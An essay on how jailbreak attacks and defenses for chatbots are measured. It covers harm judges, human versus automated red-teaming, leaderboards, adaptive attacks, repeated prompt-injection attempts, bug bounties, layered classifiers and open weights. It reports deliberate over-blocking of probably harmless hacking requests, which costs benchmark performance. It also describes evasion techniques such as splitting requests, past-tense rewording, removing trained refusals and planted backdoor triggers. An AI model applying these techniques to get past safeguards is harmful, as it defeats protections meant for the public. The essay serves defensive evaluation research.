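An evaluator can check a spam filter's answers against a list of correct labels. A chatbot, by contrast, writes free text, its users can send it anything, and its operator may change it at any time. In their 2026 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that these differences make attacks and defenses harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for image classifiers. This hinders worst-case measurement more than deployment protection, because an operator can often protect a system without formally defining the problem.

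### Harm has no formal definition

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. Scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the model's answer is harmful. Early studies looked for set phrases in the answer. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge, a practice Rando and colleagues call circular. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Non-experts struggle too, since few can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

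A judge can also make a defense look better than it is. If the defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the harmful answers that get past the filter will tend to be ones that the judge also misses. The measured attack success rate may then be close to zero even though attacks work.

Judge errors are a serious problem for worst-case measurement because a search for the answer the judge scores as most harmful may find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warn that even a new version of the same judge can change the results drastically. They also note that some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may then reflect that design choice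 rather than poor robustness.

An operator can instead consider what an attacker would gain from the model's answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. The score depends on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the severity is zero.

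One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same answer today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A worst-case figure would stay the same, because the model and its output haven't changed.

A definition based on real harm also lets the provider play down a failure. SecurityWeek editor Kovacs reported Anthropic's reply to a researcher who claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model released to the public in June 2026. Anthropic said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If so, attackers gained little, but the model may still have answered requests that its developers meant it to refuse.

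### Nothing limits the input

Researchers limited pixel changes so that the right answer for an image would stay the same, since replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. But a developer may want a chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb, no matter what the user writes. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful equivalent of the pixel limit for language models, and researchers almost always let the attacker send any text.

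Some researchers think this makes the defender's job easier, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and needn't work out when they would be correct. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, and that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

There are far too many possible texts to search thoroughly for the worst case, and some are irrelevant, such as a prompt that already contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Chen and colleagues could calculate bounds for text defenses only because they limited how many tokens the attacker could change.

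Evaluators also can't rely on one of the 2019 guide's checks, that an attack with no restrictions should always succeed. According to Schwinn and colleagues, even unrestricted attacks on chatbots fail unless people put in considerable manual effort, so evaluators can no longer conclude from such a failure that their test of a particular defense is flawed.

The goal of protecting deployed systems is easier to apply to language models than the goal of measuring worst-case performance, because real attackers such as spammers never had to stay within a set distance of an original input. People who attack a chatbot are limited by their skill, money and patience, and by how soon the provider closes their accounts.

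### Human experts find failures that programs miss

Programs are better than people at finding adversarial images, but people are still better at finding jailbreaks. A program can raise a pixel value slightly and check whether the loss goes up, but it can't change a word slightly, and nobody has a formula for the loss when the goal is a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time, even against undefended models, but that researchers came close to 100% by combining these attacks with prompts written by people.

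*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human expertise adds. The team, led by the research group FAR.AI, tested four commercial models in July 2026 using combinations of 67 known techniques. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 combinations guided by experts |
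|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the first two models, the experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that the automatic random search had already exposed. So the search was a good guide to which models and subjects were weak, but it greatly understated how weak they were.

The zeros establish little about the worst case. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work is probably below 0.3%. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work. The team also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. The zeros are much more reassuring for an operator worried about people who copy tricks from internet forums.

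Relying on human experts to attack language models makes worst-case results hard to compare, because the results depend on who took part and how long they spent. This is less of a problem when the goal is to protect a deployed system, since the likely attackers are also people.

### Models that change without notice

Schwinn and colleagues recall a 2023 study in which attacks built on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Providers soon updated some of those models to resist the attacks. Outsiders still don't know whether the updates made the models more robust in general or only blocked the published attacks.

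This means that nobody can repeat the original worst-case test or compare a new attack with an old one on the same model. A quick, quiet fix may be exactly what the provider's users need, but the provider's own results also go out of date. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological weapons fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose.

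### Narrow problems for science

Because of these difficulties, Rando and colleagues advise researchers to study real harms if they want to improve security, and narrow, formal problems if they want to advance the science. Breaking a popular chatbot has little scientific value if other researchers can't tell what counted as success or test the same model again.

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues independently made more detailed proposals for the scientific part. They suggest testing one simple behavior at a time, such as whether a model will use slurs when told to, because a program can detect slurs much more reliably than it can judge harm. They would also test attacks on goals with a known solution. For example, a developer could train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Since a prompt that reveals the key is known to exist, an attack that never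 gets the key must have missed it.

Planting a trigger in a language model to test an attack is the same idea as planting an adversarial example in an image classifier. But if the trigger were a random password and the model gave no sign when a guess was partly right, failing to find it would reveal nothing about how well the attack finds ordinary jailbreaks.

To make results repeatable, Schwinn and colleagues want academics to work mainly on open models, including small ones, and to prefer well-documented attacks to the newest ones. Companies could help by keeping fixed versions of their commercial models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

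Rando and colleagues also raise a good objection to their own position. Real systems have filters and monitor their users, so a defense that does well on the narrow problem may fail in practice, as happened with defenses against small perturbations. People found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. They discuss another objection, that language model research looks harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to the real one.

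These objections are strong reasons to keep studying real systems, but the results of such studies remain hard to measure. Schwinn and colleagues present the narrow problems as a complement to realistic tests.

### Whether a defense works and how hard it is to break

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defenses for language models with adaptive attacks, most of which succeeded more than 90% of the time. They say they wanted to learn whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They accept a defense that would take more computation to break than anyone has, as encryption does, but not one that relies on an attacker being unwilling to run a cluster of ordinary chips for a day.

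This is the right question for measuring worst-case performance, and it is close to the 2019 guide's idea of an "infinitely thorough" adversary. An input that makes the model fail counts as a failure no matter how long it took to find.

A company that runs a service needs to know how much a defense raises the cost of an attack, as well as whether the defense can be broken. Suppose an attack on an undefended chatbot costs $50. One defense raises the cost to $60 and another raises it to $50,000. Both count as broken, but the second would deter anyone who expected to earn $1,000 from the attack.

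The company still has good reason to test with the strong attack. The inventors of most of the twelve defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and a buyer who believed them would have been badly misled. An attack that is hard to carry out can also become easy once somebody automates it or posts it online. The company should therefore test with the best attacks it can get and record the resources each one took to develop. Nasr and colleagues leave the question of how efficient such attacks could be to future work.

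### How providers and institutes judge safeguards in use

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, says it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Testing only whether the safeguards could be broken would therefore not distinguish these systems. The institute also recorded how long its experts took. For one leading system, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For another, released six months later, they had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours.

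Expert time mainly measures deployment protection, because it estimates how much effort an attack takes. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But the seven hours are the time needed to find the jailbreak for the first time, and anyone who gets a copy of it needs much less. The protection was also uneven, and the same model could be much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology.

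Timm and colleagues report that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They use their tests to set a minimum standard, and stress that meeting it doesn't guarantee security. Failing it is more informative, because it means an attacker with a few hundred dollars can probably jailbreak the model.

#### Success after many attempts

The success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the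 extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. The actual success rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so some cases must have been much harder than others, and an operator can't predict the effect of repeated attempts from the first-attempt rate alone. The most relevant figure for protecting a deployed system is the success rate at the number of attempts a real attacker would get. Allowing more attempts brings the test closer to measuring the worst case, but only for the attack used.

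#### Bug bounties

Some providers pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used such a program to compare four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

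| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

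The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust of the four, but one flaw is very little evidence for estimating a rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 flaws per 100,000 attempts, which includes the oldest version's rate. The evidence that the final version needs less computing power is much stronger, since it used only 3.5% as much as the oldest version.

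A bounty reasonably imitates attacks by skilled outsiders who want a reward, so it gives an operator some evidence of how well a deployed system is protected. It is weaker evidence about the worst case. In the bounty for the third version, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

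#### False refusals

The final version refused 0.05% of real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless requests it refused may be lower. The refusal rate matters only for protecting a deployed system, since a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect worst-case score for harmful answers even though nobody would use it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many hacking-related requests that were probably harmless. This gives its classifiers a "safety margin", so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them may reach only requests that would do little harm. The margin can also lower performance on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards and scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, according to a developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*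 (paddo, 2026). paddo says that the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Providers can also loosen safeguards that turn out to be too strict. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut the number of biology questions that the system passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

#### Speed of repair

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government imposed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on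 July 1, after 19 days.

Those 19 days include negotiations with the government, so they aren't an accurate measure of how fast Anthropic can fix a flaw. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is almost no evidence about the worst case, since the next attacker will try something else. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The fix may have prevented little harm, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

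Repair speed still matters to an operator. If two services have equally frequent and severe jailbreaks, but one provider fixes each in a day and the other takes a month, attackers have about thirty times as long to use each jailbreak on the second service.

### Whether layers of safeguards are enough

Many providers no longer try to build a model that never fails. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it combines safety training, classifiers and later checks for misuse. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that such layers may be sufficient if they make failures rare enough, and agree that these defenses have clearly protected users from harmful content.

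*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested layered defenses on a sample of prompts written by people trying to break the system. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. Adding an input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

The benefit of layering defenses depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% if the same attacks fool both. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes were more independent between a text classifier and a simple detector applied to the model's activations than between two text classifiers. But an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that fool both layers.

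Rando and colleagues mainly object that complicated, secret systems are hard to test. Outside researchers can't see which layer stopped an attack, adapt their attacks to it properly or repeat one another's work. Rando and colleagues fear that these systems may seem safer while researchers understand their safety less well, and they cite earlier cases in computer security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

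A provider can partly answer this objection by giving selected testers more access than the public gets. Government testers have already broken layered systems, and developers used the findings to improve those systems. This access helps protect deployed systems but does less for science, because other researchers still can't check the result.

Rando and colleagues also distinguish progress against typical attacks from progress in the worst case, where they see barely any improvement. How much this matters to an operator depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. An operator can tolerate a few jailbreaks that produce insulting poems. But if a jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people, even a very rare success adds a lot to the expected harm, so protecting the deployed system requires something much closer to a worst-case guarantee.

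### Hosted models and released weights

These repairs and account bans work only if the provider runs the model on its own computers. A developer who releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't take them back. According to the AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier. The developer can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

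Several of the measures above mean little for released weights, because the number of attempts is unlimited, nobody can close the attacker's account, and a jailbreak that works today will always work on that copy. The attacker also has more power than in an ordinary white-box test, because they can retrain the model as well as choose its input. Rando and colleagues note that allowing retraining would make no sense in a test of an image classifier, since the attacker could simply make the classifier inaccurate.

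For such a model, evaluating how well a defense protects the deployed system is almost the same as measuring its worst-case performance when attackers are allowed to retrain the model. The defense would have to be in the weights. The institute reports early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

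Hosting also lets a company offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. Mythos lets them do work in cybersecurity or biomedical research that Fable's safeguards may block. If Anthropic released the weights, this arrangement would stop working, because anyone could run the model without Fable's classifiers.

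Safeguards on hosted models can't keep a capability from attackers forever. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. An evaluator using this standard would test whether a safeguard holds for those few months, which is much easier to achieve than never being broken.

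Nobody can remotely change a downloaded copy of a model's weights. This makes released weights harder to protect but better for scientific work, because researchers can attack exactly the same model years later and see whether their methods have improved.
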